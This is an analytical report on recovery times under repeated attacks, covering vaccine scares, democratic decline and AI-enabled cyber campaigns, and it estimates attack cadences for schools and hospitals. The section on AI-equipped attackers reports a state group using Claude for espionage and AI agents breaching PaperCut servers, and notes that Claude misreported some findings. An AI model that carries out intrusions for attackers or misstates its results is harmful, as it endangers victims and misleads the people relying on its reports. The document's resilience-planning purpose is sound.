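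Institutions recover slowly partly because officials appointed during their decline stay in their posts. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. After the party lost power in 2023, the Tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to make public media less political. Removing the judges is hard because a government that breaks the rules to do it weakens the rule of law it wants to restore.

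### Two vaccine scares

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and MMR, the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Later research found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Official figures for England show that about 91% of two-year-olds had received the vaccine in 1997–98. Coverage fell to 80% in 2003–04 and returned to 91% in 2011–12, about fourteen years after the scare began.

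Fourteen years probably overstates the recovery time, because that measure assumes no further attack. British newspapers covered the story for years, especially heavily in 2001 and 2002, so parents were exposed to the scare repeatedly. The rise from the lowest point took eight years, and recovery from a single scare that caused an equally deep fall might take closer to that.

Protection against measles, however, took longer than fourteen years to recover. The coverage figure describes only each year's two-year-olds, so a child who missed the vaccine in 2003 could still be unprotected when the figure recovered. In 2012 and 2013, an outbreak centred on Swansea in Wales led to about 1,200 reported cases, many in older children and teenagers who had missed their doses. Vaccinating those who had been missed required separate catch-up campaigns.

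In the Philippines, confidence fell faster. From 2016 the government gave Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, to nearly 850,000 children. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine posed a risk to people who had never had dengue. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines in general are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018, according to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. The share who agreed at all, strongly or not, fell less, from 97% to 65%, according to Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2019), *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*.

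The table compares this broader measure of confidence with vaccination coverage. The confidence figures for 2022 and 2024 come from the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London. The coverage figures, from WHO and UNICEF's *Philippines* (2026), are for the first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

| Year | Adults who agree that vaccines are safe | Infants given the first dose, WHO and UNICEF estimate | The same, government report |
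|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 97% | 83% | 63% |
| 2018 | 65% | 87% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| 2024 | 92% | 82% | 69% |

In 2024, more than six years after Sanofi's announcement, confidence was still five points below its 2015 level. The pandemic probably delayed the recovery. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage of vaccines, reports that confidence appeared to be rebounding by 2020, when Covid arrived. UNICEF (2023) reported that confidence in childhood vaccines fell by about 25 points during the pandemic.

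Vaccination itself followed a different course. WHO and UNICEF put first-dose coverage at 87% in every year from 2016 to 2019. They had surveys only for 2016 and 2019 and filled in the years between, so they could have missed a short dip. The government's reports show a fall from 81% in 2016 to 66% in 2018. WHO and UNICEF think doubts after the dengue scare may have contributed, along with problems delivering vaccines to remote areas. By 2024 confidence had almost recovered, but estimated coverage had dropped to 82%, in a year when the programme reported being out of vaccine for seven months.

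An analyst who used confidence to estimate coverage would therefore have reported a huge outage in 2018 that the coverage estimates don't show, and missed a real one in 2024. Even so, the study of television coverage links the scare to lower vaccination and later outbreaks of measles and polio, and more children could have missed later doses or other vaccines while first-dose uptake held steady. School programmes may also have suffered more than clinics. In October 2024 the education secretary said that willingness to be vaccinated had dropped from at least 90% to around 40% after the scare and had not recovered (The Star, *Philippine education and health ministries relaunch school-based immunisation programme*, 2024).

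### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. If Slovic is right, attackers have a lasting advantage, because one bad event can undo the effect of many good ones. He reasoned that people notice bad events more than good ones, give them more weight, and find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

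The evidence came from 103 college students, who rated how 45 imagined news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant.

Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested the idea again in 2004 with 396 people in Britain and news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but most people interpreted events to fit the views they already held. Since most of the British public opposed such food, this alone would make bad news seem more powerful. Only people with middling views showed a clear bias towards bad news itself. An institution that starts with firm public support may therefore lose less trust from a scandal than Slovic's argument implies, while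 one that most people already distrust will struggle to benefit from good news.

Both studies asked people to rate imagined events, and neither measured how long trust took to return. The timed cases suggest that recovery takes somewhat longer than decline when the decline is gradual. MMR vaccination coverage in England fell for six years and took eight to rise. In the average democratic turnaround, democracy scores fell for 2.9 years, stayed at the bottom for more than two, and then rose for 3.7. The gap is far wider in a systemic banking crisis, where a run can take hours and incomes take years to recover, but lost trust is only one reason incomes stay low.

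### Attacks on a fixed date

The tempo ratio can badly mislead when a function matters mostly on one day. Suppose a county needs three days to restore its voter register and attackers damage it once a year. The ratio is 3 ÷ 365, or less than 0.01, which looks very safe. If the attacks came at random, the register would have about a 1 in 120 chance of being down on a given election day. If an attacker strikes the evening before the vote, the register will almost certainly be down on election day. The same attack a week after the election would do little harm.

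For functions with a fixed deadline, the analyst should compare the recovery time with the time left before that deadline. A three-day repair is fast enough if the attack comes a week before a vote, but too slow if it comes the night before, no matter how long ago the last attack was. The same applies to payments. A payroll company that loses its systems for two days mid-month may not delay any wages, but if it loses them on payday, every employee it serves is paid late.

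An institution has more time to recover if someone can move its deadline. A tax office can extend a filing deadline in an afternoon, but postponing or repeating an election is slower and more damaging. Bianchi and colleagues note that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election because of evidence of Russian interference. Voters did not elect a president until May 2025, more than five months after the planned second round. A backup that works on election day, such as a printed voter register, can make postponement unnecessary.

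### Why a ratio above one may not mean collapse

When recovery takes years, even rare attacks produce a high ratio. If a democracy needs nine years to recover and suffers one damaging attack a year, the ratio is nine. Incomes take about six and a half years to recover from a systemic banking crisis, so one crisis a year would give a ratio of about six and a half.

An obvious objection is that such ratios predict more institutional failure than actually occurs. Parliaments, courts and banks go through scandals every year, so by this reasoning few of them should still be working. Yet V-Dem's brief finds that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, and those democracies have had scandals too.

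Most scandals are far smaller than the shocks that produced these recovery times. Suppose public acceptance of election results normally stands at 100, and each year people regain half of whatever acceptance has been lost. If a scandal lowers acceptance by two points every year, acceptance eventually swings between 98 and 96. If each scandal lowers it by twenty points, it swings between 80 and 60. Counting acceptance as recovered once it is within half a point of 100, recovery from a single small scandal takes two years, and recovery from a single large one takes more than five. Both recovery times are well above the one-year gap between scandals, but only the large scandals push acceptance below a floor of 70.

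Repeated blows to trust may also do less damage each time. People who have heard many accusations may pay less attention to the next, and those who have already lost faith have little trust left to lose. Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding that people interpret news to fit their existing views gives this some support, but it also implies that good news will persuade fewer of the distrustful. Planners cannot count on the effect, however. Filipinos' confidence in vaccines fell sharply a second time during the pandemic, only a few years after the dengue scare.

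Argentina's coups did not become less damaging over time either. According to Nord and colleagues, its democracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.11 after the 1930 coup, from 0.49 to 0.27 after the 1962 coup, and from 0.52 to 0.10 after the 1966 coup. They date the country's three successive turnarounds to 1950–60, 1962–64 and 1966–74, and the army seized power again in 1976. About two years passed between the end of each recovery and the start of the next decline. The tempo ratios were all below one, at roughly 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, yet Argentina spent twenty of the twenty-six years from 1950 to 1976 in decline, at the bottom or in recovery.

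## Estimating how often an AI-equipped attacker can do damage

After finding the recovery time, the analyst needs the attack interval to calculate the tempo ratio. This interval is the number of weeks between attacks that degrade the same function. Accounts of AI-run attacks rarely include it. They give speeds instead, such as how many seconds an attacker took to break into a group of networks, and the analyst has to work out the interval from these.

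A 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools, libraries and offices run on their own servers to manage printing, shows how far apart the two figures can be. The maker released emergency fixes for two flaws on 27 August, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI agents to attack servers that still lacked the fixes. The security company GreyNoise counted at least 440 servers broken into by 2 September and identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries.

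### Attempts, break-ins, control and damage

The attacker started from an empty workspace at 14:45 UTC on 31 August and got into a real victim's server in Australia just under four hours later. By 21:00 the attacker had an account that controlled nearly every computer on that victim's network. The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour, then slowed to about 11 an hour for the rest of the day.

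The 11 break-ins in 26 seconds do not show how often an attacker could disable a single organisation. The agents hit 11 different organisations and could not keep up the pace for even an hour, and GreyNoise does not report that any of the 11 stopped working. An analyst who used the average gap of 2.4 seconds as the attack interval for a hospital that needs ten days to rebuild would get a meaningless tempo ratio of about 365,000.

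To avoid this mistake, the analyst should count attempts, break-ins, full control and damage separately. Attempts are the least informative count because software can repeat them with almost no effort. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second investigation of the campaign, found that the attacker fed 517 targets into one run and had set the software to retry failures up to 100 times. A single server could therefore account for 100 attempts. A record from the same day lists 291 targets as failures, although the agents had broken into some of them but could not get any further.

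Break-ins are more informative, but most of them led to little. The agents stole passwords from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive secrets from 147. They gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. In at least one case, a web firewall, which filters the traffic reaching a site, kept them out.

The figure of 12 is low partly because the attacker didn't try everywhere. GreyNoise found that some victims went untouched for days after the break-in. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. A more persistent attacker might therefore have reached many more than 12.

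GreyNoise reports no outage at any victim. It could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut led to extortion. The password theft is a real harm, but it falls outside the test because repair can't make the passwords secret again. For the function of keeping the school's computers working, the campaign had produced no known damaging attacks by the time GreyNoise stopped observing it.

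### How other campaigns compare

A year earlier, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times making several requests a second. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

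Human approval probably did little to slow the group. In one example, Claude worked on a target for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, one person could run more than twenty such operations at once. Claude's errors were a bigger obstacle. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its findings.

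In October 2026 attackers targeted two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, points out that nobody knows whether that attempt would have worked on a real server. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions within a day, but by 22 October nobody had confirmed a break-in. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, the German cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster and found the flaws harder to use than it had thought.

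A week later, GreyNoise had seen six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The article also describes a separate campaign against firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Investigators believe the attacker in that campaign was Chinese. The attacker had AI tools installed and narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240.

| Campaign | Attempts or targets | Break-ins | Taken further | Known loss of function | Source |
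|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | About 30 targets | A handful | Data stolen from some | None reported | Anthropic |
| PaperCut, 2026 | 517 targets in one run | 440 servers | 12 networks under full control | None reported | GreyNoise, Blackpoint |
| PHP flaws, to 29 October 2026 | Millions of attempts | At least 6 | Not reported | None reported | Riley, Greig |
| Firewalls, October 2026 | 240 targets | 24 firewalls | 2 firewalls | One firewall crashed for good | Greig |

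In the two campaigns with full counts, between 3% and 8% of break-ins went further. These are small samples with different definitions of "further", but they give an analyst a starting point for estimating how often an attacker can do damage, which the number of attempts does not.

The PHP case also led to outages without any break-in. Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution. The analyst should count such shutdowns separately from other outages, because the defender chooses when they start and can end them once the fix is in place, with nothing to rebuild.

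### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Many warnings about AI-enabled attacks concern how soon a flaw is first exploited after it is published. In October 2025, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that defenders could no longer count on having time to fix a flaw after it becomes known. By the end of August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, had warned that AI could speed up attacks beyond defenders' ability to respond, according to *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026).

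VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, has some of the best figures for 2026. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* covers 495 flaws for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 29% in 2025. A defender who took 80 days to install each fix would be too late for about half of these flaws, and even one who installed every fix on the day the flaw was published could be too late for nearly a quarter.

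Faster first use doesn't necessarily mean more frequent attacks. Suppose one flaw a month turns up that an attacker can use against hospitals, and the attacker needs 120 days to prepare each attack. If AI cuts the preparation to 80 days, every attack comes 40 days sooner, but there is still one a month. Attacks become more frequent only if the attacker finds more usable flaws or uses each one in more attacks. Garrity's data contain little sign that attackers are finding more usable flaws, since they used about 200 within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

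Other counts grew faster. Rapid7, another security company, found that confirmed use of newly published serious flaws roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. The companies use different catalogues and definitions, so an analyst should probably treat anything from no growth to a doubling each year as plausible. Even a doubling is far smaller than the jump in speed that 11 break-ins in 26 seconds suggests.

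### Why most new flaws never become attacks

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find. Researchers and companies had recorded about 100,000 in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. It had been 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Attackers had exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI, 14 of the 1,061 in Garrity's sample, or 1.3%.

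The low share of flaws that attackers use offers limited reassurance, because if it holds steady while the total doubles, attackers are using twice as many flaws. The share has also fallen partly because the total has grown. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate this share because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total without any change in attacks.

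The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide than the share. The US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose by 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in October 2026, and attackers had used one of them at the time of release.

Neither the share nor the number translates directly into an attack interval. The PaperCut attacker needed only two flaws to break into 440 servers, while attackers may have used another flaw on the same list for only one break-in. Garrity also warns that attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw, so the surge in new flaws in 2026 may lead to attacks in 2027 and later.

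### What slows the next attack on the same target

Once a school has installed the PaperCut fix, the attacker needs another way in. How long it takes to find one depends on how quickly victims fix their systems and how quickly new flaws appear, and both have recently changed in ways that help the attacker. Tenable, a security company, finds that organisations are taking longer to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. A month after the PHP fixes, researchers described a related flaw that reopened the same route (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

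Attackers may also start finding flaws themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, reports that AI agents run by China-linked hackers discovered and exploited a flaw in medical-imaging software. The essay by Schneier and his co-authors had suggested that this kind of research might become part of the attack itself. If it becomes routine, using up flaws will slow attackers much less, and the estimates below will need revising.

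Defenders also react once they notice a campaign. GreyNoise and its partners worked around the clock to notify the PaperCut victims. Anthropic spent ten days banning the spies' accounts as it found them. US federal agencies had until 29 October, eight days after the announcement, to install the PHP fixes. Frequent attacks also give defenders more chances to notice, so a fast pace tends to be hard to sustain.

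Attackers may compromise the easiest targets first. Of the 78 organisations that the PaperCut agents entered in the first hour of the main campaign, eight (about 10%) ended up under full control, compared with four (about 1%) of the roughly 360 other victims. The attacker's failure to follow up may explain some of that drop, but either explanation would make the first hour a poor guide to the next month.

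Criminals and spies also have little reason to hit the same victim every week. A criminal who wants a ransom gains little by attacking a school that is still down from the last attack, and a spy who causes an outage will probably lose the access needed for spying. Records of crime and espionage are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would strike if the goal were to keep a service down. Such an attacker might return as soon as the service is running again. The pairs of ransomware attacks that the FBI warned about show that an intruder who still has a way in can return quickly.

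### Saving up access for one large strike

In the firewall campaign, the attacker left 22 of the 24 firewalls alone after installing a way back in. Attackers can save up access like this. An attacker with full control of twelve school networks could disable one a month for a year or all twelve on the same morning. Either way, there are twelve damaging attacks in the year, one on each school.

Some schools stay down longer if twelve are attacked at once than if one is attacked each month. Suppose the region has three crews, and each crew takes ten days to rebuild a school. With one attack a month, each school is back after ten days. If all twelve go down at once, the crews can rebuild only three at a time, so the last three are back after forty days. The average interval between attacks doesn't reflect this difference. The analyst should therefore estimate the largest number of targets the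 attacker could hit at once and calculate how long recovery from such an attack would take.

How much access an attacker can hold at any time depends on how fast it comes in and how long it lasts:

access held = new access gained per week × average number of weeks before it is lost.

If an attacker gains full control of two networks a week and defenders take five weeks on average to find and remove the intruder, the attacker will hold about ten networks at a time. If defenders cut that time to one week, the attacker will hold about two. A large strike also uses up the attacker's access to the networks it holds, and at two networks a week the attacker needs about five weeks to gain another ten.

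### Physical attacks

AI speeds up planning far more than it speeds up transport. Suppose saboteurs need ten days to plan an attack on a substation and four days to obtain materials and travel to the site. If AI reduced the planning to an hour, they could strike about every four days instead of every fourteen. Even faster planning could not bring the interval below four days. For larger campaigns, the limit may be factory output, such as the number of drones a country can build each week.

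Attackers who reach physical equipment through computers, as in the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, avoid most of this delay. An engineered pathogen also needs few deliveries because it spreads on its own. For other attacks, an analyst should base the estimated frequency on the attacker's supplies, vehicles and people.

### The record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI-run campaign that repeatedly disabled a vital service. The closest case in the table is the firewall that crashed and never came back online, which may have been an accident. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, the main hacking cases were espionage against more than 20 organisations, a group's development of ways to exploit software flaws, and data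 breaches by a criminal gang.

The record could easily be incomplete. Blackpoint learned how the PaperCut attacker used AI because the attacker left working files in a folder that anyone on the internet could open. A more careful attacker would have looked like a very active criminal working without AI. Criminals have also used AI to write ransomware, so AI may already have contributed to outages that nobody attributes to it. The lack of recorded cases is a reason to keep the low estimate low, but not to omit a high one.

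### A low, middle and high estimate for schools

Because so much is uncertain, the analyst should give three estimates of the cadence and state the assumptions behind each. A simple way to build them is to multiply three numbers:

damaging attacks per year = campaigns per year × targets under full control per campaign × share of those that the attacker disables.

The PaperCut campaign provides enough data to try this for education. Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to schools, universities and similar bodies. The attacker took sensitive secrets from 67 of these and gained full control at seven. For simplicity, this example counts the 204 as separate schools and uses working school computers as the function.

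The low estimate assumes one campaign like this a year, with full control at seven schools and an outage at one in ten of those. The middle estimate assumes a campaign every three months and an outage at one in three of the controlled schools. The seven schools had no outages, but this is weak evidence against a share that high, because there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none if the true share were one in three. The high estimate assumes a campaign every month, which is about how long the related PHP flaw took to appear, and that the attacker turns all 67 thefts of secrets into full control and disables every one of those schools.

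| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Schools under full control per campaign | 7 | 7 | 67 |
| Share of those disabled | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 | All |
| Damaging attacks per week, all 204 schools | About 0.01 | About 0.2 | About 15 |
| Average attack interval for one school | About 290 years | About 22 years | About 3 months |
| Schools disabled in one campaign | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 67 |

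The tempo ratio for one school should use the interval for that school. The weekly total shows how much work shared repair crews would face, and the last row shows how much of that work could arrive at once.

All three estimates assume that the same 204 schools remain vulnerable to each new campaign, which is too pessimistic for schools that improve their defences. They also leave out every other kind of attack. If a school already suffers an outage from ordinary criminals once every 20 years, the analyst should add the two yearly rates. In the middle case, the total is 1/22 + 1/20 outages a year, or roughly one every ten and a half years.

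The high estimate is more than a thousand times the low one, and each of the three assumptions contributes roughly a factor of ten. Better evidence on any of them would narrow the range considerably. The easiest to check is probably the share of schools under the attacker's control that it goes on to disable, because someone could ask the seven schools a year later whether they had an outage.

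## Calculating the tempo ratio and reading the result

Once the analyst has a recovery time and an estimate of how often attackers succeed, the tempo ratio takes one line:

tempo ratio = attempts per day × share of attempts that do damage × recovery time in days.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the number of damaging attacks per day. Suppose attackers make 40 attempts a day on the hospital network, and one in 200 locks the hospital's computers. That is 0.2 damaging attacks a day, or one every five days. If the rebuild takes ten days, the ratio is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so on average two more damaging attacks arrive during each rebuild.

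The analyst has to count attempts the same way for the first two numbers. Counting every retry by the PaperCut attacker's software might multiply the attempts by a hundred, but it would also divide the share that do damage by a hundred, so the ratio would not change. If the analyst instead multiplied a count of retries by a success rate per target, the ratio could be up to a hundred times too high.

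The recovery time should be the mean, not the median. For the power lines that failed just before Hurricane Ike, an attack every four days would give a ratio of about 0.2 with the median repair time and just over 0.75 with the mean.

The three numbers can also affect one another. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats unfixed software flaws as a queue that defenders work through, and finds a highly non-linear link between the shortage of defenders and the rate of successful attacks. If the hospital's staff stop installing fixes because they are rebuilding machines, more of the attempts during the rebuild may succeed, and a ratio based on quiet months would then be too low.

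### When an attack lands during a repair

The share of time the hospital's computers will work depends on both the ratio and what another attack does to an unfinished repair. The three rules below therefore give different results for the same ratio of 2. All three assume that attacks come at random, so an attack is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was.

Under the no-added-work rule, a hit during a repair changes nothing. An example is a saboteur who cuts a power line that is already down and that crews are going to replace anyway. After each repair, the line works until the next hit, which takes one attack interval on average. It is then down for one recovery time. If r is the tempo ratio,

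share of time in full function = attack interval ÷ (attack interval + recovery time) = 1 ÷ (1 + r).

Replacing r with M ÷ B in the result gives B ÷ (M + B), the level at which Kott and colleagues' supply vehicle settles.

Under the restart rule, each hit destroys the progress so far, as when ransomware locks the rebuilt machines along with the rest. The hospital is then in full function today only if no hit has landed in the last ten days. To find the chance of that, divide the ten days into n short slices. The average number of hits in ten days is r, so each slice has a chance of about r/n of containing one, and the chance that every slice is free of hits is (1 − r/n)ⁿ. If r is 1, this comes to 34.9% with ten slices, 36.6% with a hundred and 36.8% with ever finer ones. The limit is

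share of time in full function = e^(−r),

where e is the constant 2.718. The same formula applies if every hit needs its own repair and there is always a free crew to start on it.

Under the queue rule, every hit adds its own ten days of work, and a single crew has to do all of it. On average, r days of work arrive each day. The crew can do one day of work per day, so if r is below one, it is busy for a share r of the time, and

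share of time in full function = 1 − r.

If r is 2, the backlog grows by one day of work every day, as it did in the hospital example at the start. Even when r is exactly 1, the crew falls further and further behind, because it can't use its idle days to repair damage from attacks that haven't happened yet.

| Tempo ratio | No added work | Restart | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
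| 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0%, endless backlog |
| 2 | 33% | 14% | 0%, endless backlog |

With random attacks, a tempo ratio of 1 is a true threshold only under the queue rule. Under the other two rules, function doesn't change abruptly at 1. It is already poor at 0.5 and worsens steadily as the ratio rises, but it keeps returning.

A ratio below one can also be far too high. A hospital that must be fully working 90% of the time needs a ratio of at most 0.11 under the no-added-work rule, 0.105 under the restart rule and 0.10 under the queue rule. With a ten-day rebuild, it can have no more than about one damaging attack every three months. To be fully working 99% of the time, it would need attacks to be nearly 1,000 days apart. In a sector of similar firms that each have their own repair crew, the same percentages are the average share of firms working at any moment.

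The average outage also gets longer. With a ten-day repair and a ratio of 0.5, it lasts 10 days under the no-added-work rule, 13 under the restart rule and 20 under the queue rule. At a ratio of 2, it lasts 10 days under the no-added-work rule and 32 under the restart rule, and under the queue rule it may never end. A hospital that kept a two-week buffer of drugs because its rebuild takes ten days would run out in many of the longer outages.

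A determined attacker has reason to time its strikes rather than hit at random. Under all three rules, one hit removes at most ten days of full function, so over the long run the hospital is fully working at least 1 − r of the time, whatever the timing. The attacker can push it down to that minimum by never striking during a repair. At a ratio of one, an attacker who strikes on the day each repair ends can keep the hospital down permanently, even if hits during a repair add no work. To do this, the attacker needs a way in ready on each of those days. An attacker who has to strike whenever a usable flaw turns up will do less damage, closer to the figures in the table.

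### When repair depends on what still works

The three rules assume that repair goes at the same speed however much is broken. But a grid operator needs running power stations to restart those that have shut down, and a hospital needs some working computers to rebuild the others. A badly damaged system of this kind recovers slowly at first, and another attack in that period may prevent it from recovering at all.

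In *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018) developed a method for modelling repeated disturbances. They let a system recover for a fixed time (the flow), subtract a sudden loss (the kick) and repeat. One of their examples is a model fishery that holds 100,000 tonnes of fish when undisturbed and dies out if the stock falls below 20,000. They compare two harvest schedules that both average 48,000 tonnes a year. Taking 12,000 tonnes every three months eventually leaves the stock swinging between about 73,000 and 85,000, while taking 40,000 tonnes every ten months makes it collapse.

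For the hospital network, let F be the share of function that remains, and let recovery follow the logistic curve that ecologists use for population growth:

daily recovery = F(1 − F) ÷ T.

F appears because the working parts help to restore the rest, and 1 − F because only broken parts can be restored. The recovery time constant, T, sets the overall speed. If T is ten days, the network regains 2.5 percentage points a day at half function, but only 0.9 points a day at 10% or 90%. T is shorter than the recovery time, since this network needs about 33 days to get back to 95% after a loss of 60%.

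Now suppose each blow removes a share h of full function. The network can survive only if it can regain h before the next blow. It does so fastest across the middle of the range, from (1 − h)/2 to (1 + h)/2, because recovery is quickest at half function. The logistic curve has a convenient property here: the ratio of working to broken parts, F ÷ (1 − F), grows by a factor of e in every period T. Across the middle range, that ratio has to rise from (1 − h) ÷ (1 + h) to (1 + h) ÷ (1 − h), so it has to grow by a factor of (1 + h)² ÷ (1 − h)². The shortest survivable interval is therefore

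T × ln[(1 + h)² ÷ (1 − h)²] = T × ln[1 + 4h ÷ (1 − h)²],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Meyer and colleagues derive the same boundary in a different form. If blows come closer together than this, the network loses more in each round than it can regain, wherever it starts.

For blows of 60% and a T of ten days, the shortest survivable interval is 27.7 days. If attackers strike every 25 days, function falls to 40% after the first blow and then recovers. Just before each of the next six blows it has returned to the following levels:

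| Blow about to land | Day | Function just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 25 | 89% |
| Third | 50 | 83% |
| Fourth | 75 | 79% |
| Fifth | 100 | 74% |
| Sixth | 125 | 66% |
| Seventh | 150 | 44% |

The seventh blow takes 60 points from a network that has only 44, leaving nothing to rebuild from. An observer on day 75 would have seen three strong recoveries, each short of the previous level by a shrinking amount (11 points, then 6, then about 5), and could reasonably have concluded that the network was settling somewhere above 70%. Early recoveries are therefore weak evidence that a system can keep recovering. A better sign is that function just before each blow has stopped falling, though that takes more than two or three rounds to establish.

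Smaller, more frequent blows can do the same average damage without destroying the network. Blows of 9.6% every four days remove 2.4 points a day, the same as blows of 60% every 25 days. The network survives the 9.6% blows because the shortest survivable interval for them is just under 3.9 days. Its level falls from about 64% to 55% with each blow, then recovers before the next. Meyer, Fusco and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models*, use the same pair of cases, with T set to one, to show that a model of steady damage can miss a collapse. Steady damage of 2.4 points a day looks survivable because the network can regain up to 2.5.

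The tempo ratio ranks these two cases in the wrong order. If recovery means a return to 95%, the ratio is about 1.3 for the network that collapses and about 1.8 for the one that survives. Whenever repair depends on what still works, the analyst needs to know how much damage each attack does as well as the interval between attacks.

| Function lost in each blow | Shortest survivable interval if T is ten days | Average damage at that interval, in points a day |
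|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 days | 2.5 |
| 20% | 8.1 days | 2.5 |
| 40% | 16.9 days | 2.4 |
| 60% | 27.7 days | 2.2 |
| 80% | 43.9 days | 1.8 |

Repeated blows also leave a system with less margin for other losses. The network that swings between 55% and 64% would start to collapse if a fire or a power cut took another 20 points just before a blow. In the fishery with quarterly harvests, an extra loss of about 35,000 tonnes would be fatal to the stock, although the undisturbed stock could recover from losing almost 80,000.

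Real blows vary in size and timing. Meyer and colleagues prove that a system like this one survives any random mixture if it could survive the largest blow repeated at the shortest interval. For the hospital network, that covers any sequence in which no blow exceeds 40% and no gap is shorter than 17 days. If even the smallest blow at the longest interval would destroy the system, any mixture eventually will. Between these two cases, their method can't determine whether the system survives, and the analyst would have to simulate many random sequences.

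Recovery drills usually start from a small outage, which reveals little about the point at which resilience fails. Meyer and colleagues compare two model fish populations that recover from a small loss at the same rate and are equally far from the point of collapse. One withstands much heavier harvesting because it grows faster when it is well below its normal size. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, explains that repeated blows keep a system away from its normal state, so its recovery speed in that disturbed state determines whether it is pushed past the point of collapse. A hospital that wants to know T should therefore time a rebuild with half its computers missing.

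The result also depends on whether each blow removes a fixed amount or a share of what is left. Schreiber (2025), in *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, studies populations that lose a fixed proportion at each disturbance and asks whether they grow, on average, when very small. The hospital network would survive blows that remove 60% of whatever is working at any interval above 9.2 days. At 25 days, function would return to about 87% every time. Malware that reaches a similar share of the running computers in each attack fits this proportional case, while an attacker with a list of 600 machines to destroy is closer to the fixed-amount case.

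The logistic curve comes from biology, where it describes populations that regrow by reproducing. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) points out that infrastructure does not recover by itself, because people outside the system have to repair it. Outside help can restart a system that has shut down completely, as France's grid helped to do for Spain in 2025. The flow-kick calculation is therefore too pessimistic for a single hospital that can bring in a specialist firm with its own equipment. It fits better when an attack is so widespread that it also hits all the likely helpers.

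### When damage grows between attacks

Some compounding damage reduces a system's ability to cope. *An optimal replacement policy under variable shocks and self-healing patterns* (2024) models a system that accumulates damage from random shocks, heals at a constant rate, and fails when the damage crosses a limit that falls as the system ages. The system can fail because a large shock pushes the damage over the limit, or because the limit falls to the level of the damage while the system is still healing.

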